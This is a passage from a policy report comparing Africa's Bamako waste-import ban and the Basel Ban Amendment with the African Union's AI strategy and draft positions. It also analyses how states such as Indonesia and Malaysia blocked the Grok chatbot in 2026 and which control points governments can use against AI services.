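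Arab states, most African states and China opposed adding any country to the list, and the EU would have admitted only Monaco. South Africa instead sided with Brazil, Chile and others who wanted to develop criteria for joining. The parties agreed to leave the list unchanged until the amendment entered into force. They also adopted detailed lists of hazardous and non-hazardous wastes, which should have met Canada's and Australia's objection, but neither country had ratified the amendment by April 2026.

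The treaty was unclear about how many ratifications the amendment needed. Puckett put the number at 63 in 1997, while Webster-Main put it at 62 in 2002. Others counted three quarters of the current membership, a target that rose whenever a new country joined. Indonesia and Switzerland led an effort to settle the question, and in October 2011 the parties agreed on a fixed number. It was 66 of the 87 states that had been parties in 1995, according to the Basel Convention's *Entry into force of amendment to UN treaty boosts efforts* (2019). Croatia became the 66th of these to ratify in September 2019. By then 97 countries had ratified, according to Agence Europe's *Ban on shipment of hazardous waste from rich to poor countries* (2019), but those that had joined Basel after 1995 didn't count towards the 66.

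### What the amendment does and leaves out

The amendment places the duty on the exporting country. Germany, for example, must block shipments of hazardous waste to Ghana, whether for disposal or recycling, even if Ghana's government would accept them.

The ban has several gaps:

- It binds only states that have accepted it. The Basel Action Network counted 104 at the end of April 2026, out of 191 Basel parties. Canada, Japan, Australia, New Zealand and South Korea were not among them, and the United States still hadn't joined Basel.
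- It doesn't cover household waste or mixed plastic waste, as Kuepouo points out. Italy and Tunisia have both ratified it, but it would not have stopped the containers of household waste that an Italian company sent to Sousse in 2020. A separate change to Basel made exports of mixed plastic subject to the importing country's consent, according to the Environmental Investigation Agency's *Basel Convention scores a major victory in the war on plastic pollution*, but consent is a weaker protection than a ban.
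- Waste that is hazardous only under a country's national law can still go abroad for recycling. Costa Rica reserved its position in 1995 because of this.
- It places no duty on exporters that aren't on the list. Kuepouo names China and India among the sources of waste dumped in Africa.

The last gap would matter a great deal for AI. A rule that copied the list would cover American developers and miss Chinese ones.

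### How much Bamako contributed

Webster-Main attributes the amendment largely to "a strong push by African nations". The record supports crediting African negotiators. They had demanded a global ban before 1989, Senegal and Egypt were among the eight countries that negotiated the final 1994 text for the ban's supporters, and Kante chaired the 1995 meeting. But African governments wrote the Bamako Convention because they had failed to get a global ban in 1989. The same campaign produced both the convention and the amendment, so it is hard to say that the convention caused the amendment.

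The timing also counts against a large role for the treaty. Bamako took effect in April 1998, after the Basel parties had adopted the ban and defended its list of countries. The Basel Convention's *Decision II/12*, the 1994 ban, recalls the G77's 1992 request, and *Decision III/1* (1995), which contains the amendment, recalls the 1994 decision, but neither mentions Bamako.

The G77 probably contributed most to getting the ban adopted, because its unity made a vote winnable. If it had split, the EU's weaker proposal would have had a good chance. European governments contributed most to compliance. The EU accepted the amendment in September 1997 and changed its own shipment law to apply the ban, as the ACP-EU Joint Assembly noted. Companies there therefore had to follow the ban more than twenty years before it had legal force internationally.

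The parties disagreed about whether recycling was a good reason to keep trading, and campaign groups supplied evidence on this. Greenpeace had examined more than 50 recycling operations outside the OECD and brought photographs and chemical analyses to the talks. Puckett and Fogel were campaigners, so they may overstate how much this evidence mattered.

Bamako may have helped in smaller ways. It showed that African governments would refuse waste even when recycling could bring in money, which made it harder for exporters to say they were meeting a demand. It also gave other regions a text to copy. In 1992 El Salvador joined the Central American agreement modelled on Bamako, and two years later it was one of the eight countries negotiating for the global ban. This is the best evidence that the regional treaty influenced the global ban, though El Salvador might have supported a ban anyway.

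Joining Bamako seems to have done little to make governments ratify the global ban. In the Basel Action Network's table, only 11 of the 29 Bamako parties have ratified the amendment. Mali, which hosted the Bamako conference, and Senegal have not. Nigeria, Ghana, Kenya and South Africa have all ratified it without joining Bamako. Senegal, the Comoros and the Democratic Republic of Congo were already Basel parties in 1995, so their ratifications would have counted towards the 66. African governments therefore bear some responsibility for the long delay.

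### The Cartagena Protocol

In the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety, importing states won a stricter global rule without first writing a regional treaty. Talks began in 1996 under the UN's Convention on Biological Diversity. Most developing countries wanted the right to approve living genetically modified organisms before they arrived. Tewolde Berhan Gebre Egziabher, an Ethiopian scientist, spoke for the African states and became the main spokesman for the wider group. The opposing group was Argentina, Australia, Canada, Chile, the United States and Uruguay, most of them large crop exporters. The talks collapsed in Cartagena, Colombia, in February 1999, but governments adopted the protocol in Montreal in January 2000.

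The protocol requires notice to the importing state before the first shipment of an organism meant for release into the environment, such as seed. The importing state has up to 270 days to decide, and its silence doesn't count as consent. It may refuse even if the science is uncertain. But exporting countries kept bulk grain for food, animal feed or processing out of this procedure. A country that approves such a crop only has to report the decision to a shared database, and importers control shipments through their own laws. The Organization of African Unity produced a stricter model law on biosafety in 2001, after the global rule was in place.

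The United States, Canada, Australia and Argentina have never become parties to the protocol. Their exporters still seek approval abroad, because an importing country can reject a shipment. In late 2013 China began rejecting American maize that contained a genetic trait it had not approved. American farmers sued Syngenta, the Swiss company that had sold the seed, and in 2017 it agreed to pay about $1.5 billion to settle. Zambia refused genetically modified maize as food aid during the shortage of 2002, before the protocol was in force, and aid agencies had to find other food for the country.

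China and Zambia could both enforce their refusal of genetically modified grain because grain arrives in bulk loads that officials can stop at a port or land border, and a simple test can detect the modification. Only China's refusal cost a seed company enough to affect how it launches a product worldwide. An African bloc that refused an AI model would be in a position closer to Zambia's.

### The time it took

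The amendment took effect 28 years and ten months after the Bamako conference. Getting the exporting countries to agree took a little over three of those years. More than 24 years passed between the amendment's adoption and its entry into force, partly because countries disputed how to count ratifications. Bargaining directly with the exporters produced the quickest result. Europe made its promise in Lomé IV 19 months after African ministers condemned dumping in May 1988. The Cartagena Protocol took about seven years from the start of talks to its entry into force in September 2003.

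If African states adopted a treaty on frontier AI in January 2027 and the later steps took as long as they did for waste, the main producing countries would agree to a global rule in the spring of 2030. The first large exporter would accept it in 2033, and it would become binding internationally in late 2055. Abungu and colleagues forecast that highly capable AI will arrive by 2034, so at most the first two steps would come in time. Even a three-year delay would span many generations of models.

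Delay does less damage to a rule on waste than to one on AI, because the chemicals that leaked in Koko in 1988 were just as poisonous in 2019. Even so, Allan (2021), in *How to Regulate Our Waste-Full World*, finds that governments have often failed to anticipate new kinds of hazardous waste. An AI rule would stay useful longer if it gave importing states a lasting right to advance notice and refusal, as the Cartagena Protocol does for seed, than if it named particular models or dangers. Governments would still have to agree on which models it covered. The Basel parties first adopted their ban in 1994 and took almost four more years to agree on lists of the wastes it applied to.

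## What the African Union has agreed on AI, compared with Bamako

African ministers first asked for a common position on AI in 2019. The African Union (AU) has since produced a continental strategy, several communiqués from its security council and an unfinished draft of the common position. None of these texts obliges a member state to refuse a foreign AI model or to demand anything of its developer. An older AU treaty on cyber security comes closer to doing so, though its drafters were probably not thinking of AI.

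### What governments adopted in Accra

The 2019 request came from a committee of communications ministers meeting in Sharm El Sheikh. They asked member states to form a working group on AI and put a common African stance first on its list of topics. In November 2023 the same committee approved an outline for a strategy. The AU Commission, the Union's secretariat, held online consultations in April 2024, and in July the Executive Council, where foreign ministers sit, adopted the finished text in Accra. The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) covers the years 2025 to 2030 and has five focus areas:

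- *Benefits:* using AI in farming, education, health, public services, climate adaptation and security, and making African companies more competitive.
- *Risks:* protecting rights, safety, the environment, and African cultures and values as AI spreads.
- *Capabilities:* electricity, broadband, computing power, data, skills and research.
- *Cooperation:* joint work among African states and a stronger African part in global talks.
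- *Investment:* public and private money for AI, at national and regional level.

A later chapter adds governance as a sixth area and divides the six into fifteen areas of action. Only four of the fifteen are mainly about preventing harm: regulation, information integrity, ethical principles, and technical standards for safety and security. Most of the others concern wider use of AI or the means of building it.

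The AU's timetable has two phases, separated by a review in 2027. In the first, covering 2025 and 2026, the AU and its members were to write national strategies, set up governance frameworks, create an advisory board, choose centres of excellence and seek funding. The second begins in 2028 and contains the main projects. Some of the first phase is probably late, since in April 2026 ministers were still asking the Commission to explore setting up an African centre of excellence on AI.

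The strategy is not binding. Member states did not sign or ratify it, and it contains no penalties. Most of its recommendations begin with verbs such as "support", "promote" and "encourage", and each government is supposed to carry them out through its own national strategy. The AU plans to track progress with an African AI readiness index and an online dashboard, so a government that did nothing would risk little more than a low score on the index.

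The strategy's call for action also places few demands on companies. Member states are to write rules for the safety of "advanced and complex AI Systems". Private companies are to invest and help Africa build its datasets, computing power and skills. The actions listed for companies do not include safety tests or incident reports.

### Safety and foreign models in the strategy

The strategy calls for AI that is "safe and secure", and defines this in terms of computer security. Outsiders must not be able to break in, data must not leak, and operators must find and contain any breach quickly. The definition does not cover harmful outputs, such as a chatbot's advice on how to commit fraud.

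Elsewhere the strategy warns more broadly that generative AI and large language models are advancing fast and creating new dangers of three kinds. Digital risks include cyberattacks, scams and child abuse images. Political risks come from synthetic media that erode trust in government. Physical risks arise as companies and armies build AI into infrastructure and weapons. A footnote credits a British government paper on generative AI, so this passage, the closest the strategy comes to frontier safety, came from outside Africa.

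The strategy doesn't define general-purpose or frontier models and sets no threshold like the EU's. It doesn't discuss biological weapons or models that resist human control. It mentions existential risk once, in the chapter on diplomacy, which makes the Commission responsible for leading Africa's part in global debates on the subject.

The AU's drafters saw foreign AI systems as both a threat and something to acquire. They worried that AI built elsewhere would not suit African conditions, that outside influence through AI could weaken national sovereignty, and that English-language models would spread the outlook of rich countries. They mostly proposed building alternatives with African data, languages and start-ups, but they also wanted partnerships with private companies to give African governments access to advanced AI. The worry about poor fit could have led the AU to require suppliers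 to test models locally before selling them, as Nwonye proposes for West Africa, but the AU set no such rule.

### The nearest things to an import condition

The strategy sets no condition on imported AI, but several of its proposals could become one.

The most ambitious proposal is a regional AI Ethics Board, independent of governments. It would review applications from research groups that want to develop "novel, large-scale AI systems" that could significantly affect African societies. On a broad reading, this covers an American company training a model that millions of Kenyans will use. But the proposal doesn't require foreign developers to apply, give the board power to refuse applications, or mention models already on the market. If only African laboratories applied, the board would be stricter with them than with the companies whose models Africans mostly use.

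The education chapter is more practical. It recommends "pre-emptive validation mechanisms", at both national and institutional level, for AI systems that schools intend to use. These checks would take place before deployment and apply to foreign and local chatbots alike. Education ministries could enforce them fairly easily in state schools by not buying or approving products that fail.

Other proposals would cover more of the public sector. The strategy lists public procurement and the approval of AI used as a medical device among the gaps that new regulation may need to fill. It calls for standards for government purchases of AI, but another chapter calls for "innovation-friendly" procurement, and the two aims could conflict. It also recommends public registers that list the AI systems in use in each country, the incidents they have caused, and how to complain. It recommends impact assessments,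 both before and after introduction, for systems that might harm women and minorities.

All of these except the Ethics Board regulate the institution that uses AI. A government could make them stricter than EU law by, for example, requiring an outside test of every model that a public hospital uses. They would not cover someone who uses the same model on a phone. They would need national laws or a treaty to become binding, though the AU plans to write model legislation that its members can adapt.

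The African Union's AI strategy warns that AI would bring a "massive introduction of electronic waste" to Africa, but it does not mention the Bamako Convention there. The convention is also missing from the strategy's list of the continental frameworks it builds on, which includes those on data, education, space and trade. The strategy was apparently written without the waste treaty in mind.

### The ministers' demands of April 2026

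The AU's Peace and Security Council, a 15-member body that deals mainly with conflicts, has gone further in its language than the strategy. At its first meeting on AI, in June 2024, it took an optimistic view of the technology. *From Optimism to AI Realism* (Dersso and Habu, 2026), an article for the Addis Ababa think tank Amani Africa, describes the ministerial meeting of 16 April 2026 as the start of a more realistic approach.

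In the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026), ministers stressed the need for "Africa's AI sovereignty in the entire AI ecosystem". They did not define sovereignty, but they wanted Africa to shape and control its own AI technology. That goal is distant, since Africa has about 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to Amani Africa's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

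The communiqué is more specific about industrial policy. It supports policies that promote data localisation, technology transfer and the disclosure of source code. Each would ask more of a foreign developer than the strategy does:

- *Data localisation* means keeping data on servers inside a country or region. For a hosted model, a strict version would force the developer to process Africans' data in Africa or stop handling it.
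- *Technology transfer* means passing on know-how, equipment or rights, usually to local firms.
- *Disclosure of source code* means handing over the instructions from which a program is built. The communiqué doesn't specify who would receive them.

The stated purpose of these policies is "digital catchup", and they would do little for safety. A frontier model's behaviour depends mainly on its parameters, so an agency with only the source code could not run the model or learn how it would respond to a dangerous request. Permission to test the model would be more useful to a safety regulator, but the ministers did not ask for it. Localisation could help a regulator in one way, by putting a server within reach of an inspector.

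The communiqué doesn't order member states to adopt any of this. The council also can't stop members from making their own arrangements with foreigners, even on matters much closer to its mandate. It has repeatedly expressed concern about foreign military bases in Africa, but neither its protocol nor the AU's founding treaty lets it ban them, as the Institute for Security Studies' *Peace & Security Council Report* (2026) points out. Presumably it couldn't stop a government from buying a foreign chatbot either.

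### A common position still in draft

The ministers also asked the Commission to speed up work on the Common African Position on AI, which is to cover AI's effects on peace, security, democracy and development. The council had called for the position in March 2025, together with an African Charter on AI. That month the AU also set up an advisory group on AI, governance, peace and security. The group met in Nairobi in December 2025 to discuss its plans, including the common position, according to Amani Africa. In March 2026 the council asked the Commission to include issues affecting women in the position. A month later it was still unfinished, and there is no public record that the AU has adopted it since.

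The plan for a charter seems to have become vaguer. In AU practice a charter is usually a treaty, like the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights. The council called directly for one in 2025, but in April 2026 it advocated the "progressive development" of "frameworks/charter", which would allow the AU to stop at another non-binding document. The council also tied the result to humanitarian law and human control, which suggests that a charter written through it would deal mainly with weapons and war. Amani Africa's *October Monthly Digest 2025* (2025) records that the council had asked for a separate common position on that subject in October 2025.

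The campaign against waste dumping moved faster than the AU's work on AI. Within 20 months of condemning dumping in May 1988, the Organization of African Unity (OAU) had a group of experts drafting a convention. About the same time has passed since the call for an AI charter, and the AU has not announced a drafting group. The OAU also had one clear demand, a ban on the waste trade, and could measure a draft global treaty against it. Neither the strategy nor the communiqué contains a comparable single demand for frontier AI.

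A common position would still be useful if it were finished. The Institute for Security Studies gives the Ezulwini Consensus of 2005, on reform of the UN Security Council, as the best-known example. African states have also coordinated on climate finance and on buying COVID-19 vaccines. But the institute finds that they are most united on symbolic and governance questions, and less so when a government's survival, alliances or material interests are involved. They should therefore find it easier to agree on demanding a bigger African voice in AI governance than on a rule that might lead to a country losing access to a model, or annoy the US or China. The Ezulwini case also shows that a common position may not achieve its aim, since African states still have no permanent seat on the Security Council.

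The UN's first dialogue on AI governance took place on 6 and 7 July 2026 (Spiniello), apparently before the AU had adopted its position. In September, South Africa pushed separately for the UN General Assembly to commit countries to developing a global framework (Whitehead, 2026, *South Africa Seeks UN Commitment to Global AI Governance Framework*). Five months earlier, the South African government had withdrawn its own draft AI policy.

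### Two treaties that could bind

The AU has a binding treaty that affects AI, the Malabo Convention on cyber security and data protection. Members adopted it in 2014, and it entered into force on 8 June 2023, after reaching the required 15 ratifications. It now has 16 by Kimumwe's count, while Bamako has 29.

Under the African Union's Malabo Convention, an organisation may not send personal data to a country outside the AU unless that country protects it adequately or the national data protection authority approves. This rule should apply when a hospital in a party state sends patient records to a model hosted in the United States. The convention also protects people from decisions made by a computer alone that have legal or other serious effects. Both rules are stricter than American federal law, but they resemble the EU's and apply to any software that handles personal data, whether weak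 or powerful.

The cybercrime chapter is less well known and more relevant to frontier models. Article 29 requires parties to adopt regulations that make information technology vendors have independent experts assess their products for vulnerabilities and safety. Vendors must then tell consumers about the flaws and the recommended fixes. The article also criminalises importing or distributing programs designed or specially adapted for committing offences. A chatbot or an AI agent is plainly an information technology product, although the drafters probably had insecure software and hacking tools in mind.

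A party could therefore argue that it already has a duty to require outside testing of foreign AI models. Such a requirement would be stricter than the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53. There are good objections to relying on the article. "Safety guarantee" is vague, and a developer would say that it refers to security flaws, which don't include answering a dangerous question. The rule also depends on each party writing and enforcing its own regulations, and there is no sign that any party has used it for AI. Still, states that wanted a testing requirement would not have to start a new treaty from nothing. Dersso and Habu also want the council to explore how members' commitments under Malabo could strengthen AI governance.

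The second treaty is a protocol on digital trade, which AU leaders adopted in February 2024 as part of the African Continental Free Trade Area. The trade area is supposed to join 1.3 billion people and about $3.4 trillion of economic output in a single market. The protocol needs 22 ratifications to enter into force. It generally forbids a party to demand the source code of software owned by someone from another party as a condition of market access. It allows exceptions for legitimate public interest reasons, under criteria set out in an annex.

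The protocol appears to conflict with the communiqué's support for disclosing source code, but mostly over African software. It protects owners from demands by other parties to the protocol, so it would restrict what Ghana could demand of a Kenyan company but not of a Californian one, unless the Californian company held the software through an African subsidiary. The purpose of the demand would also matter. A regulator investigating a dangerous fault could probably use the public interest exception, but a government that wanted the code to help local firms catch up would have a weaker case.

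Data localisation raises a similar question, because the communiqué doesn't specify whether the ministers meant storing data within each country or anywhere in Africa. Requiring data to stay within each country would work against the protocol, which encourages data to move between African countries. Storing it anywhere in Africa would fit the protocol much better and would give more countries access to the continent's few large data centres.

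### Overlapping plans

Dersso and Habu warn of policy fragmentation within the AU, because several of its bodies have started work on AI separately. They want one framework for the whole Union, based on existing African law on human rights, data protection and cyber security. An Algerian minister similarly asked for an integrated continental framework at the April meeting, according to the Algeria Press Service's *AU Peace, Security Council* (2026).

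The AU's work on AI is spread across several bodies. The Commission's infrastructure and energy department led work on the strategy, while its political and security department is responsible for the common position. The AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, has written its own plan for the same years, the *AI Roadmap for Africa*. The strategy proposes an annual conference on AI safety and security, and in February 2026 the AU's heads of state decided to hold an annual AI for Africa conference. In November the AU called on countries to write AI threats into their national plans on women, peace and security (Whitehead 2026, *African Union Calls for AI Threats and Online Abuse of Women*). Each of these efforts may be reasonable, but they all draw on the same small pool of officials who understand AI.

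Groups of African countries have also made their own agreements on AI. Seven southern African countries agreed on a statement about AI in Windhoek in 2022, with help from UNESCO. In July 2026 six French-speaking West African countries adopted a shared AI governance framework (Whitehead, 2026, *Six Francophone West African Countries Adopt Shared AI Governance Framework*). The advocacy organisation Niyel led that initiative and announced it alongside the UN dialogue in Geneva. Such a text creates legal duties only if governments turn it into law.

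The International Organisation of La Francophonie, whose members are mostly French-speaking states, has since held a forum on digital governance. *La Francophonie Convenes First Digital Governance Forum* (Whitehead, 2026) describes French-speaking Africa as building a "fourth AI rulebook". *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that the East African Community had a draft AI strategy before its ministers by November. The Community deserves more attention than this draft suggests, because its council of ministers can issue regulations that bind member states. If its members agreed, it could make AI law without a new treaty, though a strategy doesn't use that power.

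National rules are at an early stage. When the AU adopted its strategy, only six members had stand-alone AI strategies: Algeria, Benin, Egypt, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal. Kenya has since drafted an AI bill that follows the EU's approach, as Ethiopia's does. Supporters of a continental rule stricter than the EU's would therefore have to persuade countries that are copying the EU. South Africa has no AI policy to point to, so neither it nor Kenya, two of the continent's largest technology markets, offers much of a model for such a rule.

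A foreign developer that faces a continental strategy, three or four sub-regional frameworks and a set of unfinished national bills has no single African requirement to meet, so it can wait or launch in the easiest country. Overlap is not always harmful, because competing texts can produce better ideas, and the OAU's ban came after several countries had already passed harsh laws against dumping.

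### The strategy and the waste treaty side by side

The Bamako Convention is a binding treaty and the AU's AI strategy is not, so comparing them is slightly unfair to the strategy. The comparison still shows what the AU would have to add if it wanted a rule on AI as strong as the convention's rule on waste.

| | Bamako Convention (1991) | Continental AI Strategy (2024) |
|---|---|---|
| Object | Keep foreign hazardous waste out of Africa | Spread AI for development and reduce its risks |
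| Definition of the hazard | Four tests, any one of which is enough | Broad lists of risks, with no test for a dangerous system |
| Duty on members | Prohibit all imports from outside the treaty | None, only recommended actions |
| Penalty | Parties must make illegal imports a crime | None |
| Duty on exporters | None that binds a state outside Africa | None; the AU seeks their investment and technology |
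| Institution | Secretariat, conference of the parties and national "Dumpwatch" bodies | Proposed ethics board, advisory board and safety centre |
| Money | Small annual dues, which most parties had not paid by 2020 | No budget; plans for a fund and a financing strategy |
| Ratification | Ten needed; 29 parties | Not needed |

Neither text imposes duties on the foreign companies responsible for the danger, and neither has reliable funding. The strategy has the advantage of wider coverage, since the whole AU adopted it, including Nigeria, Kenya and South Africa, which never joined Bamako. Agreement was easier to get because the strategy required nothing of those governments.

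The largest gap is in the definition of the hazard. A customs officer can at least check whether a substance is on Bamako's list, but the African Union's strategy has no criteria a government could use to refuse a particular model as too dangerous.

### Why AI didn't get a ban

African governments want access to AI, whereas they adopted the Bamako Convention to keep hazardous waste out. Imported waste earned fees for a few officials and companies but left others with poisoned land. The African Union's AI strategy cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that generative AI could add $2.2 trillion to $4.4 trillion a year to the world economy, and calculates that a 5% share would bring Africa $110 billion to $220 billion a year. These figures are speculative, but they show the economic gains the drafters hoped for.

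A ban works for something governments never want, because officials only have to identify it. For a useful product, governments need conditions that let in safe versions and keep out dangerous ones. Someone then has to test the product, which takes more money and skill than turning back a shipment.

The difference also changes how neighbours behave. Each government had a reason to want its neighbours bound by rules on waste, but a country with lenient AI rules may get the early product launches, pilot projects and data centres, so each government has a reason to stay open while its neighbours are strict. A regional treaty could solve this by binding them all, but countries would be more tempted to stay out of it than they were with Bamako, which many did not join.

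Campaigners for a waste ban could cite Koko as evidence of harm, but AI has no equivalent case in Africa. The strategy acknowledges that evidence on the social and economic impact of AI in Africa "is lacking". Harms such as a biased loan decision or a mistranslated prescription are real but scattered, and victims may never learn that AI was involved.

The choice of drafters probably mattered as well. Legal and environmental experts worked on the waste treaty, while the AU gave the AI strategy to its infrastructure and energy department, whose job is to get things built. UNESCO provided technical support, and police, human rights and counter-terrorism bodies also contributed. But officials responsible for spreading a technology are less likely to begin with a ban on it.

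Some African officials in the 1980s were willing to take waste for money, and Bamako also bans certain products that buyers may want, so the contrast between unwanted waste and wanted AI is only partial. Hardly any African government would publicly defend using AI to generate child abuse images or to let weapons choose targets without human control. In 2021 the African Commission on Human and Peoples' Rights called on member states to keep humans in control of AI and wanted that requirement codified as a human rights principle. A narrow ban on uses such as abuse images and autonomous weapons would probably attract more support than a ban on frontier models, because a government could accept it without giving up the products it hopes to use.

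## Whether a state can block an AI system or make it change

African states wrote the Bamako Convention for goods that arrive at a port or land border, where officers can open, refuse and return them. AI systems mostly arrive over the internet, so a state that wants to stop or change one needs other control points, such as network blocks, app stores, payments and public contracts. These work best against a company that wants to keep doing business in the country.

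### How Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok

In January 2026 Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI that is also built into his social network X. In the preceding weeks, X users could have Grok edit photos of real people to make them appear undressed. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes that people made and shared at least 23,000 sexual abuse images of children this way.

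Before restricting access to Grok, Malaysia's communications regulator sent notices to X and xAI on 3 and 8 January demanding safeguards that would prevent illegal images, as TechNode Global (2026) reported. X's replies dealt mainly with how users could report images afterwards. The regulator objected, in a statement carried by the news agency Bernama, that this ignored the risks in the tool's design. It restricted access to Grok, but not to the rest of X, from 11 January under the Communications and Multimedia Act of 1998, which covers obscene content online.

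Indonesia had blocked Grok a day earlier, the first country to do so. It relied on Article 9 of a 2020 ministerial regulation on private online services, according to Indonesia Window's *Indonesian government suspends access to Grok App*. The regulation lets the communications ministry cut off services that fail to keep out prohibited content. The Philippines announced a block on 15 January and treated the undressing feature as a cybercrime.

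None of the three governments needed an AI law. Trajano (2026), in the commentary *Grok*, points out that they had blocked sites before over pornography, gambling or illegal sales, so they already had the powers and procedures. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* counts 39 African countries with cybersecurity or cybercrime laws, though some of those laws may not let a ministry block a service.

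Michigan Public (2026) reported that X had already limited image generation to paying subscribers, which the British technology secretary, Liz Kendall, called "insulting". *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026) describes two further changes X announced on 14 January. X would stop Grok's account from editing photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, for all users everywhere. It would also stop Grok from generating new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only in places where such images are illegal. The next day The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the editing limit wasn't working yet.

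Malaysia's regulator met X on 21 January and lifted its block on Grok two days later, after confirming that X had added safety measures (Wong 2026, *MCMC lifts restriction on Grok after X implements additional safety measures*). The Philippines restored access on 21 January. Indonesia waited until 1 February, when its ministry announced that it would restore access conditionally. X had sent the ministry a letter listing steps to prevent misuse, and the ministry planned to check them and could block Grok again (VOI, *X Corp Agree to Comply with Indonesian Law*). The ministry's statement is better evidence than ContentAsia's *Malaysia, Philippines, Indonesia lift Grok block* (2026), which reported on 26 January that Indonesia's block was already over.

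Each government acted alone, and there is no sign that ASEAN as a body took part. On 27 January, Trajano urged ASEAN to agree on expectations for AI companies, including risk assessments, safer design of image tools and talks with regulators before launch. Trajano warned that country-by-country blocking could leave people unprotected where safeguards were weakest.

### How much of the change the blocks caused

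Other regulators acted in the same week, so X's announcement can't be credited to the blocks alone. Ofcom, Britain's media regulator, opened a formal investigation on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue. California's attorney general announced an investigation on 14 January, the day of X's announcement, and the European Commission had also sharply criticised xAI.

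X applied the limit on editing photos worldwide, so it was probably responding to all of this pressure. Britain and the EU could threaten much larger penalties than Indonesia or Malaysia. The limit on generating images applied only where the images were illegal, so people in those countries should have benefited whether or not their government had blocked Grok. The clearest results of the blocks were X's later letter to Indonesia and its commitments to Malaysia.

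The blocks were also quicker than the British and EU investigations. By 14 October, Ofcom had narrowed its case to illegal content but not finished it, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). The European Commission's investigation was still unresolved on 3 December. These cases could still end in large fines, whereas Indonesia and Malaysia got promises.

X's response is also evidence about whether companies will split a product by region. Siegmann and Anderljung expected companies to limit superficial changes made late in development to the regions that require them, and a filter on image requests is that kind of change. X applied one filter everywhere and another country by country. A stricter African rule on a similar feature might therefore protect Africans without changing the product for users elsewhere.

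Grok was an easy case in one respect, because anyone could see the images and existing laws already prohibited them. A regulator worried that a model could help someone plan a cyberattack might have no public evidence and would need to test the model, because it could not safely rely on the company's reports. EU law required X to assess the risks of its service every year, but Vergnolle found that none of X's three reports mentioned Grok, and one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

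### Seven control points

Network blocks are one of seven main control points. The others differ in whom they affect and in how easily people get around them.

| Control point | What it stops | Usual way around it | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network block | Casual use of a website or online service | A virtual private network (VPN) | Can block a download site, but other sites hold copies |
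| App store removal | New installations on phones | The service's website, or apps from elsewhere | Almost none |
| Payment ban | Subscriptions and other local income | Free versions, foreign cards | Almost none, because downloads are usually free |
| Cloud contract rules | Local firms renting a model from a licensed cloud company | Renting from a data centre abroad | Covers copies that run on licensed clouds |
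| Public procurement | Use by ministries, state schools and public hospitals | Staff using private accounts | Covers them, because the rule binds the buyer |
| Local representative | Foreign companies having nobody in the country who must answer to regulators | Refusing to appoint one | Little, if the developer has no business there |
| Liability | Careless release, by making it expensive | Keeping assets abroad | Covers local firms that use the model, but seldom its developer |

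Malaysia's block worked through the domain name system (DNS), which translates a web address into the numerical address of a server. Internet providers enforce a DNS block by no longer translating the address. eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that users got around the block with free or cheap VPNs, and quotes a post by Grok's account calling it "pretty lightweight". A DNS block generally applies to whole addresses, so it can't easily remove one feature from X and leave the rest running.

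A company can still lose the many customers who won't bother to get around such a block, which makes the block useful for bargaining. It is a poor defence against the few people who want to use a model in an attack, because they have the strongest reason to use a VPN.

Going through app stores is attractive because a state has to deal with only Apple and Google for most phones outside China. Both usually have more local business to lose than an AI developer does. *Undressed Images Spur Regulators* reports that three Democratic senators in the United States asked them to remove X's app over the Grok images, arguing that it broke the stores' terms. People who had already installed the app would probably have kept it.

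British law shows how a payment ban can work. In the most serious cases, Ofcom can ask a court to order payment companies and advertisers to stop serving a platform, or internet providers to block it. The court must find the order appropriate and proportionate. A ban on payments might have worked well against Grok in January, when X had limited image generation to subscribers. It would have less effect where most people use free versions.

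A state can regulate a cloud company that has buildings and customers in the country more easily than a distant developer. Huawei plans to invest $430 million in African data centres, and Alibaba sells cloud services in South Africa, according to *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety*. A state could license such companies on condition that they offer only approved models. Licensing is one of the better ways to control open-weight models, because the largest ones need expensive hardware that most African firms would have to rent.

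A ministry can refuse to procure an AI system without the state having to block it, and it can apply the same criteria to hosted and downloaded models. Rwanda's national AI policy already proposes procurement guidelines for trustworthy AI.

A local representative gives regulators someone to question and courts someone to serve with papers. The EU's AI Act requires foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint one, but exempts open-source models that don't pose systemic risk. Nigeria got a similar commitment by banning Twitter from June 2021 until January 2022, when the government said the company had agreed to register in the country. The government also sought access to Twitter's systems to delete posts it considered inappropriate or hostile. Any African bloc that encouraged members to use these powers for AI safety would have to guard against that kind of abuse.

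Liability applies only after someone has been harmed, but it can affect how a company designs its next product. Indonesia's 2020 regulation protects online services from liability for what users post if they moderate content, remove prohibited material and give officials information. Literasi Hukum, an Indonesian legal site, notes that Grok fits this arrangement poorly because the service itself provides the tool that makes the images. Court orders also have more effect where a company has its assets. Two American state attorneys general sued Musk's companies over Grok in November, according to The Star's *US states sue Musk companies over flood of sexualised images* (2026). A judgment from a Ghanaian court would be much harder to collect than one from an American court.

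### A ban on models that their home country has recalled

A bloc could try to avoid testing models itself by adapting the Bamako Convention's clause on products that the country of manufacture has banned. The rule might read, "No model withheld or recalled by its home regulator may be offered here."

The rule would not have helped against Grok, because no American regulator withheld or recalled it. The drafters would also have to specify which reasons count. An export control, like the one on Anthropic's models in June, restricts who may have a product but is not a finding that the product is unsafe. A Chinese regulator might refuse a model because it discusses politics too freely. An importing state probably wants to copy only decisions about safety, so somebody in the bloc would have to judge the reasons for each decision.

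Suppose the United States creates a regulator for frontier AI, and the regulator recalls a model for giving attackers working instructions to break into hospital networks.

If the model is hosted, its developer would probably switch it off everywhere, as Anthropic did in June. The rule matters if the developer keeps serving customers abroad. An official in Accra could check by logging in, and Ghana could then block the service or ask the app stores to remove it. But the American regulator might order only a new filter, and the developer might install it only for American users. The model would then be neither withheld nor recalled, so the rule should also cover models that the home regulator has restricted.

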